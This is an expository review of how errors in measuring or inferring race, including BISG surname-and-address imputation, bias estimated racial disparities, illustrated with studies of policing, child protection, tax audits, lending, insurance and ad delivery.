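Perceived race also depends on things that analysts normally treat as separate from it. Rose describes an experiment in which people were more likely to categorize a face as white when it was shown with a suit and tie than with janitorial overalls. Controls for class or education can therefore reduce the difference in perceived race between the groups being compared. In US survey data that Rose examined, controls for education, location and test scores shrank the Black–white wage gap, but they also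 shrank the differences in skin shade and in how often listeners classified a person's speech as Black. If speech determines perceived race, allowing for the smaller difference in speech would make the reduction in the wage gap 40% smaller. An analyst could mistake a weaker measure of race for evidence that the controls explain the gap, as can also happen with accurate controls and a noisy skin-tone score.

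Rademakers and van Hoorn followed 6,670 Americans from 1979 to 1998 and compared self-identified race with the race that interviewers assigned, each recorded at the start and end of the period. For the same people, an estimated racial gap could be more than 40% larger with one measure than with another. Most of the variation was between self-identified and assigned race. They recommend assigned race for studies of discrimination, but note that it may be more sensitive to socioeconomic status than self-identified race. The measure closest to the construct may therefore also have more differential error.

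Inconsistent perceptions of race can also help test for bias. In *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, Gera and Pierson (2024) studied drivers whom police in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once. Officers had recorded the race of 9% of these drivers inconsistently, usually as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. Gera and Pierson compared stops of the same driver, using 157,755 stops of 54,170 drivers recorded as white at some stops and Hispanic at others. Officers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they recorded the driver as Hispanic, a difference of about a quarter of the average search rate of 1.7%. Self-reported race would not allow this comparison unless drivers changed how they identified between stops.

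This comparison removes every driver characteristic that stays the same between stops, but not those that change. The result remained similar after controls for place, time and the individual officer. An officer might also decide to search first and perceive the driver as Hispanic as a result. Gera and Pierson consider this less likely, because people judge race very quickly, and argue that it would still be a worrying form of bias. If some officers deliberately recorded searched Hispanic drivers as white, as Luh's findings suggest, the estimate would be too small. Random clerical errors would also shrink it.

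It is less clear whether the effect of perceived race is the same thing as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question the common practice of equating it with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of race. Rose points out that an experiment can change perceived race only by changing something else, such as a name, clothing or skin tone, and that people may disagree about whether a response to that feature is a response to race.

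A test of how a policy affects groups may need self-identified race rather than race as perceived by others. If a credit-scoring formula uses only financial records, no loan officer perceives anyone's race, but the formula may still produce a higher refusal rate for one group. The relevant comparison then includes everyone who identifies with the group, however an observer would classify them.

### Race records in child protection

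In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) compared two measures of race for children investigated by Michigan's child protection system. The investigator recommends whether to place a child in foster care and can also change the race on the child's record. Baron and colleagues linked 220,832 investigations from 2008 to 2017 to public school records, where families had reported the child's race at enrollment. They examined how the estimated disparity changes with the measure used, without assuming that the family's report is the true one.

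The published version reports that investigators misclassified 8 to 9% of Black and white children relative to those reports. They recorded most of these children as multiracial or "other", and rarely recorded a Black child as white or a white child as Black. Researchers who compare only children recorded as Black or white therefore drop most of the misclassified children instead of counting them in the wrong group.

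Among white children left at home, 14.4% of those whose race was misclassified had another investigation within six months, compared with 17.5% of those recorded correctly. Misclassified Black children also had slightly fewer new investigations, and investigators placed 3.2% of them in foster care, compared with 3.7% of correctly recorded Black children. These lower rates do not fit a simple story in which investigators hide bias by changing the recorded race of the Black children at highest risk.

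Baron and colleagues measured what they call unwarranted disparity by comparing placement rates for Black and white children who would have faced the same risk at home. They used a new investigation within six months as a sign of further maltreatment. No one can observe what would have happened at home to children who are in foster care. But Michigan assigns cases to investigators by rotation, so different investigators get similar mixes of children. Baron and colleagues therefore extrapolated from investigators who remove almost no children to estimate how often maltreatment would recur if all the children stayed home.

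Among children who would have faced further maltreatment at home, the placement rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, using race as reported by families. Children whose race investigators recorded correctly contributed 6.2 points of this gap, and misclassified children contributed 2.0 points, or about 24%. Baron and colleagues call the 2.0 points obscured discrimination, because an analyst who has only the investigators' records would miss them.

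These figures are contributions to the total, weighted by the number of children. Roughly a tenth of the children were misclassified, so the disparity must have been about 20 points among them and about 7 points among the others. An analyst using the investigators' records would therefore estimate roughly 7 points instead of 8.3, which understates the disparity by about a sixth. The exact size of the understatement is uncertain because the standard error of the total is 3.7 points.

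The raw gap in placement rates was 1.2 points among correctly recorded children and 0.6 points among misclassified ones. Dropping the misclassified children therefore slightly widens the raw gap, even though it narrows the estimated unwarranted disparity.

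## Inferring race from names and addresses, and estimating gaps from the probabilities

Michigan's child protection investigators at least recorded a race for each child. When race isn't recorded, analysts often use BISG, which gives each person a probability of belonging to each race. Analysts must then choose how to estimate the gap from these probabilities, and different choices can give very different answers from the same data.

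### The BISG formula

Surnames vary in how well they predict race. Census figures in Tessin (2022), *Estimating Missing Race and Ethnicity Data with Surname and Geolocation*, show that 98% of people named Zhou were Asian or Pacific Islander, whereas people named Williams were 48% Black and 46% white. For names like Williams, an address improves the prediction because people of the same race often live near each other.

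BISG combines the two kinds of information using Bayes' rule. For each race r, the analyst calculates a score:

score(r) = P(r | surname) · P(r | area) / P(r)

Here P(r | surname) is the share of people with the surname who belong to race r, P(r | area) is the share of the area's residents who belong to race r, and P(r) is the national share. Dividing each race's score by the sum of the scores gives the probabilities. The formula divides by P(r) because the surname and area shares both reflect how common the race is nationally, and multiplying them without this step would count that twice.

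The next table shows the calculation for someone named Johnson. The surname shares come from Online College Math Teacher's *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026) and the national shares from the 2020 census, but the neighborhood is invented.

| Race | People named Johnson | Neighborhood | United States | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54.4% | 50% | 57.8% | 47.1 | 33.3% |
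| Black | 34.4% | 30% | 12.1% | 85.3 | 60.3% |
| Hispanic | 2.7% | 12% | 18.7% | 1.7 | 1.2% |
| Asian | 0.7% | 3% | 5.9% | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| Other | 7.7% | 5% | 5.5% | 7.0 | 4.9% |

Based on surname alone, this person is more likely to be white than Black. Adding the address reverses that ranking, even though half the neighborhood is white, because the neighborhood's Black share is 2.5 times the national share.

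A version called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also multiplies each score by P(r | first name) / P(r). Online College Math Teacher applies it to a Mary Johnson in Essex County, New Jersey. Her probability of being Black is 34% based on her surname alone, 74% after adding her county, and 72% after adding her first name. The small drop implies that Mary is about 1.5 times as common among white people as among Black people in the name data.

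Analysts long had to get the racial breakdown of people with a given first name from sources such as mortgage applications. In April 2026, the Census Bureau published these breakdowns from the 2020 census, the first census since 1990 to provide any data on first names, according to the bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).

### Where the probabilities go wrong

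BISG assumes that surname and address are independent given race, which would make a Black person in Newark as likely to be named Johnson as a Black person in Seattle. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, explain that the assumption can fail when a racial category contains several ethnic groups. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans often have different surnames and live in different places. The formula therefore underestimates the probability that someone with a Vietnamese surname in a mostly Vietnamese neighborhood is Asian. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, partly relax the assumption by using local surname counts from state voter files.

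Marriage causes another kind of error because a woman who takes her husband's surname gets a probability that reflects his race, as *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out. Suppose 10% of the women in group B have a husband's surname from another group, and the method gives them an average probability of 30% of belonging to B, compared with 70% for the other women in B. An analyst who weights women by these probabilities gives the 10% only about 4.5% of the weight. If their loan approval rate is 10 points higher than that of the other women in B, the estimated rate for women in B is about half a point too low. The bias would be larger if such surnames were more common or if the two groups of women had a larger difference in approval rates.

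These errors matter mainly because they can make the probabilities uncalibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people with a 0.3 probability of belonging to B do belong to B. Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative, as when every applicant has the same probability, equal to B's share of all applicants.

### Rare surnames and other groups

The Census Bureau publishes racial shares only for names that at least 100 people have. For the roughly 10% of the population with rarer surnames, standard BISG relies on the address alone. Dasanaike and Imai found that Hispanic and Asian voters are overrepresented in this group.

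To fill this gap, they use a text-embedding model, which turns each name into a list of 1,024 numbers so that names with similar spellings or linguistic origins get similar numbers. They train a neural network on the names in the census table to predict a surname's racial shares from these numbers, then apply it to surnames missing from the table. They train another version on the full names of voters in four Southern states, so it can use combinations of first name and surname, whereas BIFSG treats the two as independent. In tests on voters in North Carolina and Florida, the full-name version improved the predictions most. It also reduced the income-related errors that Argyle and Barber found.

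*lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) infers race without the census name table. It starts from lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. Being on a list doesn't show how likely someone with that name is to belong to the group. For example, the list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The method therefore uses the lists only to sort names into clusters, and infers each cluster's racial makeup from where people with those names live.

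For example, suppose 2% of residents have names from one cluster in an area where 10% of people belong to B, and 6% do in an area where 50% belong to B. If the names are equally common among members of the same group in both areas, 11% of B members and 1% of A members must have them. Someone in the second area with such a name then has a 92% chance of belonging to B. The method makes the same independence assumption as BISG, but it also works for groups that have no name table. Chasalow and colleagues tested it on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census and on religious sects in Lebanon's voter registry. On American voter files, it produced nearly the same estimates of group disparities as BISG.

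### Three estimates from the same probabilities

Suppose an auditor knows whether each applicant got a loan (y) and has a calibrated probability p that the applicant belongs to B. As before, z is 1 for true members of B and 0 for members of A. The auditor can estimate the gap in three ways.

- **Labels.** Assign each applicant to the likelier group, then compare the approval rates of the two labelled groups.
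- **Weighting.** Count each applicant toward both groups. Someone with p = 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a B applicant and 0.7 of an A applicant.
- **Regression.** Regress y on p. The slope is the predicted difference between someone who certainly belongs to B and someone who certainly belongs to A.

Labels produce the mixtures of true groups described earlier. The other two estimates have simple formulas. Let π be the average of p, which equals B's share of applicants if the probabilities are calibrated. In a large sample, the weighted approval rate for B is E(py)/π, where E means the average over all applicants. For A it is [E(y) − E(py)]/(1 − π). Subtracting A's rate from B's gives

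weighted gap = [E(py) − π·E(y)] / [π(1 − π)] = Cov(p, y) / Var(z)

because the numerator is the covariance of p and y, and π(1 − π) is the variance of a variable that equals 1 for a share π of people and 0 for the rest. The regression slope has the same numerator but a different denominator:

regression gap = Cov(p, y) / Var(p)

The true raw gap is Cov(z, y)/Var(z).

The weighted gap equals the regression gap multiplied by Var(p)/Var(z). This ratio is the share of the variation in group membership that the probabilities explain. It is below 1 unless every probability is 0 or 1, so the weighted gap is always closer to zero, apart from the case where both are zero. The two estimates differ from the true gap as follows:

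weighted gap = true gap − (average covariance of z and y among people with the same p) / Var(z)

regression gap = true gap + (average covariance of p and y within each true group) / Var(p)

Weighting is therefore correct if B and A applicants with the same probability have the same approval rate. This holds if a lender decides by postcode alone and the auditor also calculates p from postcodes. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the weighted estimator, gives the more general case of an algorithm whose inputs are all among the variables used to predict race. But weighting understates the gap if loan officers treat B applicants worse than A applicants with similar names and addresses. This is a serious drawback in a test for discrimination, because the auditor is looking for such treatment.

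Regression is correct if p is unrelated to approval among people who truly belong to the same group. That condition fails when people in areas with many B residents are poorer than other members of their own group. The condition is often more plausible for surnames within a neighborhood than for addresses, so some methods use the surname as an instrument for race.

Regression on an uncertain measure of race can avoid attenuation if the measure is a calibrated probability. The true value then scatters around the measure, a pattern called Berkson error, and the attenuation factor is exactly 1. The skin-tone scores discussed earlier had the reverse pattern, scattering around the true value.

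### An example with two neighborhoods

Suppose half of a lender's applicants live in a neighborhood where 10% of applicants belong to B, and the other half live where 50% do. The auditor knows only the address, so p is 0.1 or 0.5, and its variance is 0.04. B makes up 30% of all applicants, so the variance of z is 0.21. The ratio of the variance of p to the variance of z is 0.19.

First suppose the lender approves 70% of A applicants and 60% of B applicants in both neighborhoods. The approval rates are then 69% in the first neighborhood and 65% in the second. Regression divides the −4 point difference in approval rates by the 0.4 difference in the probability of being B, which gives the correct gap of −10 points. Weighting gives −1.9 points, less than a fifth of the true gap.

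Now suppose approval rates for both groups are 4 points lower in the second neighborhood, perhaps because incomes there are lower. The true raw gap grows to −11.9 points because B applicants are more likely to live there. The weighted estimate is −3.8, still far too small. The regression estimate is −20 because it attributes the whole difference between the neighborhoods to group membership.

The table adds two more cases. For the labels, the auditor marks everyone in the second neighborhood as B.

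| Approval rates | True raw gap | Weighted | Regression | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 60% in both areas | −10.0 | −1.9 | −10.0 | −4.0 |
| The same, but 4 points lower for everyone in the second area | −11.9 | −3.8 | −20.0 | −8.0 |
| 70% for everyone in the first area, 60% for everyone in the second | −4.8 | −4.8 | −25.0 | −10.0 |
| A 70%, B 60%, but 4 points higher for everyone in the second area | −8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

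In the second row, the true gap lies between the weighted and regression estimates. This happens whenever the two covariances in the bias formulas have the same sign. Both are negative in this row because B applicants do worse than A applicants in the same neighborhood, and members of each group do worse in the neighborhood with more B residents.

In the last row the signs differ, because B applicants still do worse than their neighbors but everyone does better in the second neighborhood. The two effects cancel out in the overall approval rates, which are 69% in both neighborhoods, and all three methods miss the 8-point gap. Agreement between the weighted and regression estimates is therefore not evidence that either is right.

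The auditor cannot solve the problem by controlling for neighborhood if p comes from the address alone, because everyone in a neighborhood then has the same p and there is no variation from which to estimate the gap. With BISG, surnames provide some variation within neighborhoods, but the probabilities must then be calibrated at each level of the controls, not just overall.

### Racial disparity in US tax audits

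Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used the bracketing result to study the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. They calculated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and address, using about 148 million tax returns from 2014. The IRS audited about 0.5% of those returns.

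Weighting gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. If the true gap lies between these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The smaller gap is 60% of the larger one, which implies that names and addresses explained about 60% of the variation in who was Black. The range is much narrower than in the two-neighborhood example because the probabilities were much more informative.

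Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried taxpayers may face more audits because of the rules for claiming children. If names and addresses do not fully capture this difference in marriage rates, Black taxpayers will have higher audit rates than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. Some research also finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes. Since audit rates fall with income over part of the income range, a higher estimated probability of being Black may be associated with more audits even among Black taxpayers.

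They tested both expectations by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant. Voters who can be matched to tax records may differ from other taxpayers, but reweighting the sample to resemble the national population gave similar results, as did voter records from six other states. The estimates also changed little when the probabilities came from addresses alone, which avoids the assumption that names and addresses are independent given race.

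The disparity was about 2.0 to 2.9 points among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 points among everyone else. The range for nonclaimants is less secure because the North Carolina data did not clearly establish the sign of one covariance for this group, and the gap by self-reported race was slightly larger than the regression estimate. Bracketing can therefore fail in a subgroup even if it holds for the whole population.

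These raw gaps do not show that the IRS treated taxpayers differently because of race. The IRS selects most of the credit claimants it audits through an automated process that does not use race. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the disparity to a policy of looking for overclaimed credits. In their simulations, choosing audits to find the most underreported tax of any kind led to lower audit rates for Black claimants than for others. The largest amounts of underreported tax came from claimants with business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

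*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extended the bracketing result to other comparisons, such as the difference between groups in a model's false positive rate. The method uses a small sample with recorded race to check the signs of the covariances. On voter data, its bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

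### Turning probabilities into labels

*Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* notes that the developers of BISG did not design it to assign a race to individual records. Adding up the probabilities works better, even for estimating the size of each group. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned every Florida voter their most likely race, they overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Labels do worse because they count someone with a 60% chance of being white as if they were certain to be white.

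Race labels can shrink or enlarge an estimated gap. Chasalow and colleagues show that, within a single area, labels shrink the gap if outcomes are unrelated to names among people of the same race. The errors are then nondifferential, so the attenuation formula for a two-group label applies. But auditors usually combine many areas, and differences between areas can more than offset the shrinkage.

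Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighborhoods and 100 members each of groups A and B. The richer neighborhood has 70 members of A and 30 of B, and the poorer one has 30 of A and 70 of B. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and no one in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone in the richer neighborhood A and everyone in the poorer one B finds a gap of 100 points. Weighting gives the correct answer here because neighbors of different races have the same approval rate.

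They divide the bias from labels into two parts. The first depends on how approval rates differ between A and B members in the same kind of area. If B members are approved more often than their A neighbors, mislabelling them as A raises the approval rate of the labelled A group and widens the estimated gap. If they are approved less often, this part narrows the estimated gap. The second part depends on how approval rates differ across areas within the same group. It widens the estimated gap if A members are approved more often in mostly A areas than elsewhere, and if B members are approved less often in mostly B areas than elsewhere.

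The differences between areas matter more when the auditor labels only people whose probability exceeds a high threshold, such as 80%, and drops the rest. This removes people in mixed neighborhoods, so the auditor compares only the most segregated ones. Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, predicting race only from the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract. As expected, using labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the overstatement generally grew with the threshold. Weighting by the probabilities understated the gaps, which implies that minority applicants were on average less likely to get a loan than white applicants from the same tract.

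A high probability threshold for assigning race leaves fewer people in the wrong group, but it can make the estimate of the gap worse because the people who remain are an unrepresentative sample of each group.

Even when regression on the probabilities would be correct, converting them to labels biases the estimate. In *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, Kurbucz (2026) derives the size of this bias. With two groups and no controls, using labels multiplies the true gap by the usual attenuation factor. In the first row of the two-neighborhood table, this factor is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so a gap of −10 points becomes −4. With more than two groups, using labels mixes the gaps together and distorts some more than others. The analyst can calculate the distortion from the probabilities and the controls, without knowing anyone's true race.

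Labels also make estimates look more precise than they are. They take only the values 0 and 1, so they vary more than the probabilities, and greater variation in an explanatory variable reduces the standard error of its coefficient. In the two-neighborhood example, the confidence interval from labels is about 60% narrower than the one from probabilities. In the main simulation Kurbucz reports, the interval from labels was 39% narrower and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

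The chance that a nominal 95% interval contains the true value depends on the ratio of the bias to the standard error. Under Kurbucz's formula, it is 83% when the bias equals one standard error, 48% when it equals two, and 2% when it equals four. An analyst can estimate this chance before reporting a result by using the regression on probabilities to estimate the bias, but the calculation is unreliable if that regression is inaccurate. In the second row of the two-neighborhood table, where living in the second area lowers everyone's chances, the regression estimate is wrong by 8 points, and the label estimate is closer to the true gap.

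## Measured and true gaps compared where race was recorded

The formulas for labels, weighting and regression show which way each estimate can err, but the size of the error depends on how names, addresses and outcomes are related in a particular market. Researchers can measure the error when a dataset contains both a proxy for race and a better measure, by estimating the same gap with each. In studies of loans and insurance, some gaps estimated with the proxy were little more than half their true size, and others were nearly twice their true size.

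### Small-business loans

Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied applications that small firms made from 2017 to 2019 through Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each application to several lenders. The data do not include applicants' race, so the researchers built a benchmark from photographs. They matched applicants to LinkedIn profiles, used a face-recognition model to classify each person as Black or non-Black, and reviewed all the images by hand.

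The photo-based benchmark approximates race as other people perceive it, although an online lender may never see an applicant's face. To check it against self-reports, Greenwald and colleagues used loans from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), a federal pandemic scheme in which some borrowers stated their race. The photo classification correlated at 0.87 with self-reported race, compared with 0.37 for BISG-based labels. Only about 36% of the borrowers labeled Black using BISG had reported being Black.

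When race was classified from the photos, the approval rate was 6.2% for applications from Black applicants and 8.5% for those from other applicants, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. When race was inferred using BISG, the rates were 7.0% and 8.3%, a gap of 1.3 points, which is 43% smaller. After controls for the lender, the year and the amount requested, the gaps were 1.8 and 1.1 points. Each adjusted estimate has a standard error of about half a point, so it is uncertain exactly how much BISG understates the gap.

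How the labels were drawn helps explain the result. An applicant with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labeled Black. On average, this gives the same estimated gap as weighting applicants by their probabilities. Both methods understate the gap when Black applicants are approved less often than other applicants with the same probability, and the approval rates for the four combinations of photo and label show that they were.

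| | BISG label: Black | BISG label: non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black by photo | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Non-Black by photo | 8.7% | 8.5% |

These rates imply that roughly 45% of the applications labelled Black came from non-Black applicants. Lenders approved those applicants about as often as other non-Black applicants, which raised the labelled group's average approval rate. The Black applicants whom BISG missed were approved somewhat more often than those it identified, perhaps because they tended to live in richer areas and were more likely to have postgraduate degrees. That difference alone would have widened the estimated gap, but it was too small to offset the effect of the mislabelled non-Black applicants.

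Greenwald and colleagues also consider whether lenders contribute to the understatement. If a lender expects regulators to check its approvals with BISG, it benefits from approving applicants with a high BISG probability of being Black, whatever their actual race. In their model, this narrows the gap that regulators measure but does not change the gap between Black and non-Black applicants who have the same BISG probability. They consider the data consistent with this behavior.

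The four approval rates give little direct support to the idea that lenders favored applicants with high probabilities. If lenders had done so, approval rates within each race should be higher for people labelled Black than for the others. Among Black applicants, the rate was lower for those labelled Black, and among non-Black applicants it was almost the same for both groups. Differences in income and education could be hiding a response by lenders, but ordinary labelling errors are enough to explain the smaller gap.

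Labels that also used first names predicted approvals better than BISG labels did, mostly because the non-Black applicants they mislabelled as Black had lower approval rates than those BISG mislabelled. A proxy can therefore produce a more accurate gap without correctly identifying more Black applicants.

The errors also affect comparisons between lenders. In the PPP data, Greenwald and colleagues calculated each lender's share of loans to Black borrowers from photos and again from BISG. BISG was much more likely to understate the share for financial technology companies than for small banks. A regulator who ranked lenders with BISG would tend to judge those companies too harshly relative to the banks.

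The Lendio sample is far from representative. Greenwald and colleagues could classify photos for only 11,190 of about 161,000 firms, because they required a LinkedIn profile that matched the firm and the date. They also had no measure of credit risk, so even the 1.8-point gap may partly reflect legitimate differences between applicants. These limitations matter less when comparing the two measures of race, because both were applied to the same applications.

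### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues found that, in their insurance data, a proxy for race overstated one group's gap and understated another's. They linked the self-reported race of 1.85 million licensed drivers in the North Carolina voter file to average monthly premiums from up to six insurers. The premiums are for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They assigned each voter the average for their ZIP code, age group and sex. The proxy was each voter's most likely race according to BIFSG, the version of BISG that also uses first names.

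They estimated each group's gap from white voters in three ways.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Proxy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The middle column shows how premiums would differ by labelled race if mislabelled people paid the same on average as the rest of their true group. Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, then compared the labelled groups. Voters labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than the white average, and voters labelled white would pay $0.37 more. The difference is $1.71, as the mixture formula predicts.

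With the actual assigned premiums, the proxy gap for Black voters was $3.42, 29% larger than the gap by reported race. Mislabelled voters therefore did not pay the same as the rest of their true group, most likely because both the labels and the premiums depend on where people live.

BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that is common in their area. It mislabels more white voters as Black in ZIP codes with many Black residents, and more Black voters as white in ZIP codes with few. Premiums were generally higher where more Black voters lived. So white voters labelled as Black tended to pay more than other white voters, and Black voters labelled as white tended to pay less than other Black voters. Both differences widen the gap between the labelled groups.

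Xin and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation by comparing labelled and reported counts in each of the 100 ZIP codes. On average, the labels undercounted Black voters by 541 per ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters beyond the number that the statewide share would predict, the undercount fell by about 22. It would disappear in a ZIP code with about 2,400 more Black voters than predicted, and beyond that the method would label too many people Black. (The paper defines the error as reported minus labelled voters, but its figures match the statewide totals only if the subtraction goes the other way.)

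Xin and colleagues assigned premiums in a way that favors this mechanism. Two voters of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code have the same premium, whatever their race, so nearly all the racial gap comes from where people live. The data resemble the earlier example in which everyone in a neighborhood had the same chance of a loan and using labels doubled the measured gap. Real premiums also depend on driving records and often on credit, which vary within a ZIP code, so labelling errors would probably be less closely related to real premiums. Weighting voters by their race probabilities should have come close to the correct gap in these data, provided the probabilities were calibrated within each ZIP code.

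Controls for neighborhood conditions did not remove the overstatement. After adjusting for age and sex, the Black–white gap was $2.55 using reported race and $3.26 using the proxy. Adding each ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate reduced the gaps to $1.74 and $2.27, which left the proxy estimate 31% too large. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the proxy estimates with all these controls were within about 5% of those based on reported race.

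The 73.9% accuracy that the paper gives for Black voters is the positive predictive value, the share of voters labelled Black who had reported being Black. The sensitivity, the share of voters who had reported being Black whom the method labelled Black, was only about 65%. A reader who mistook the first figure for the second would think that the method missed about 26% of Black voters, when it missed about 35%.

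### Mortgage interest rates

US mortgage lenders must collect borrowers' race, which allows another comparison. *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014) used mortgages to test a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was applying to car loans. The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders, commissioned the report. In 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million over higher loan markups for minority borrowers, whose race regulators had inferred.

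Baines and Courchane regressed the annual percentage rate on race, with no controls, for about 190,000 mortgages from a proprietary database. They ran the regression once with self-reported race and once with BISG probabilities. The gaps are relative to white borrowers, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Group | Self-reported race | BISG probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.1 | 26.4 |
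| Hispanic | 19.0 | 29.7 |
| Asian | −5.2 | −7.3 |

BISG enlarged all three gaps, including the one in favor of Asian borrowers. Regression on probabilities has this effect when the probability of belonging to a group is related to the outcome even among people of the same race. Credit and income probably created that relationship for Black and Hispanic borrowers. In the same database, BISG missed Black and Hispanic applicants more often when they had higher credit scores and incomes. With an 80% threshold, it missed 98% of Black applicants in census tracts where less than a tenth of residents were Black. BISG therefore tended to assign Black borrowers with good credit low probabilities of being Black, so the regression attributed some of the effect of credit to race.

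Baines and Courchane put more weight on the fact that BISG starts from the racial makeup of the whole adult population, although Black households are less likely to own homes. Among mortgage applicants, the average BISG probability of being Black was 11.0%, but only 7.8% were Black, so BISG overestimated the Black share by 41%. This overestimate alone cannot explain the larger gap. If the only error were that every probability was 41% too high, the regression gap would be 29% too small, because the same difference in interest rates would be spread over a larger difference in probability.

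The overcount matters more for estimates of total harm. Regulators calculated compensation by applying the estimated gap to each loan in proportion to the borrower's probability of belonging to the group. Among the mortgages, the BISG estimate was 19,072 Black borrowers, but there were 12,022. Multiplying the inflated count by the inflated gap gives a total about three times too high if loans are of equal size.

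These results do not show how far BISG overstated the gaps in car loans. Dealer markups may relate to income and credit differently than mortgage rates do, and controls for credit would probably reduce the bias. The trade group also had an interest in discrediting the method, but independent work found overstatement in mortgages too. Chen and colleagues found it with race labels based on census tracts, and Xin and colleagues report that Yan Zhang's 2018 paper *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* found it with BISG. Xin and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Ioan Voicu in which some ways of using proxies understated gaps in mortgage outcomes, so proxies can err in either direction in mortgage data.

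### Simulated audits of ad delivery

A labelling error can also hide a disparity when auditors use inferred race to choose whom to study. To test whether a social media platform shows a job ad to fewer Black users, auditors run two ads at the same time for the same audience, which is half Black and half white. Both ads face the same competition from other advertisers, so a difference in the racial mix of their viewers suggests that the platform's delivery algorithm caused it. Auditors have often built these audiences from voter files that record race, but only a few US states publish such files.

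Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, examined what happens when auditors build the audience with BISG instead. They simulated the ads, so they knew the true disparity. They took the error rates from a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. With a 50% probability threshold, about 47% of the people labelled Black were white and 3% belonged to other groups. About 14% of those labelled white were Black.

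Suppose the target audience has 15,000 Black users and 15,000 white users. A neutral ad reaches 6.5% of each group, while a second ad reaches 5.2% of Black users and 7.8% of white users. If the auditor knows users' race, the second ad has 780 Black viewers and 1,170 white viewers. Its viewers are 40% Black, compared with 50% for the neutral ad, a gap of 10 percentage points.

If the auditor relies on BISG, half of the people labelled Black see the ad at the higher rate. The second ad then has about 976 viewers labelled Black and 1,114 labelled white, so its audience appears to be 46.7% Black. The measured difference is 3.3 points, a third of the true difference.

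The smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from chance. In simulations with an audience of 10,000 and about 650 viewers per ad, true differences of roughly 4 to 13 points were statistically significant with recorded race but not with BISG labels. A larger audience narrowed this range, and a higher probability threshold also narrowed it by reducing the number of white people labelled Black. When the algorithm treated both groups equally, the labels did not create a false difference, because the errors affected both ads in the same way.

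Imana and colleagues also propose a correction that uses the label's error rates to estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad. In simulation, it detected the disparities that the uncorrected test missed, but the simulated auditor knew the exact error rates. A real auditor would have to estimate them for the audience being audited.

The understatement follows from assuming that ad delivery depends on people's true race and not on anything else related to the labelling errors. Imana and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that Meta's delivery system uses detailed behavioral data instead of BISG. But if an algorithm favored users in mostly white neighborhoods, white users in mostly Black neighborhoods would see fewer ads and would also be more likely to be labelled Black. The measured difference could then be too large, as in the insurance data. Imana and colleagues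 had expected errors in both directions before working through the model. They cite a 2022 study of Uber users by Aaron Rieke and co-authors, in which inferred race both overstated and understated disparities but was still useful for finding their direction.

### Direction, size and likely cause

Part of the variation comes from how analysts used the probabilities. The random labels in the loan study worked like weighting and understated the gap, while regression on the probabilities overstated the gap in the mortgage study. Labels based on the most likely race overstated some gaps and understated others, even within the insurance data.

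The last column of the table gives the most plausible explanation for each error. Only the insurance study separated the effect of mixing from the effect of errors related to the outcome, and the cause of the error is known only in the simulation.

| Gap | Use of proxy | Better measure | Proxy estimate | Error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
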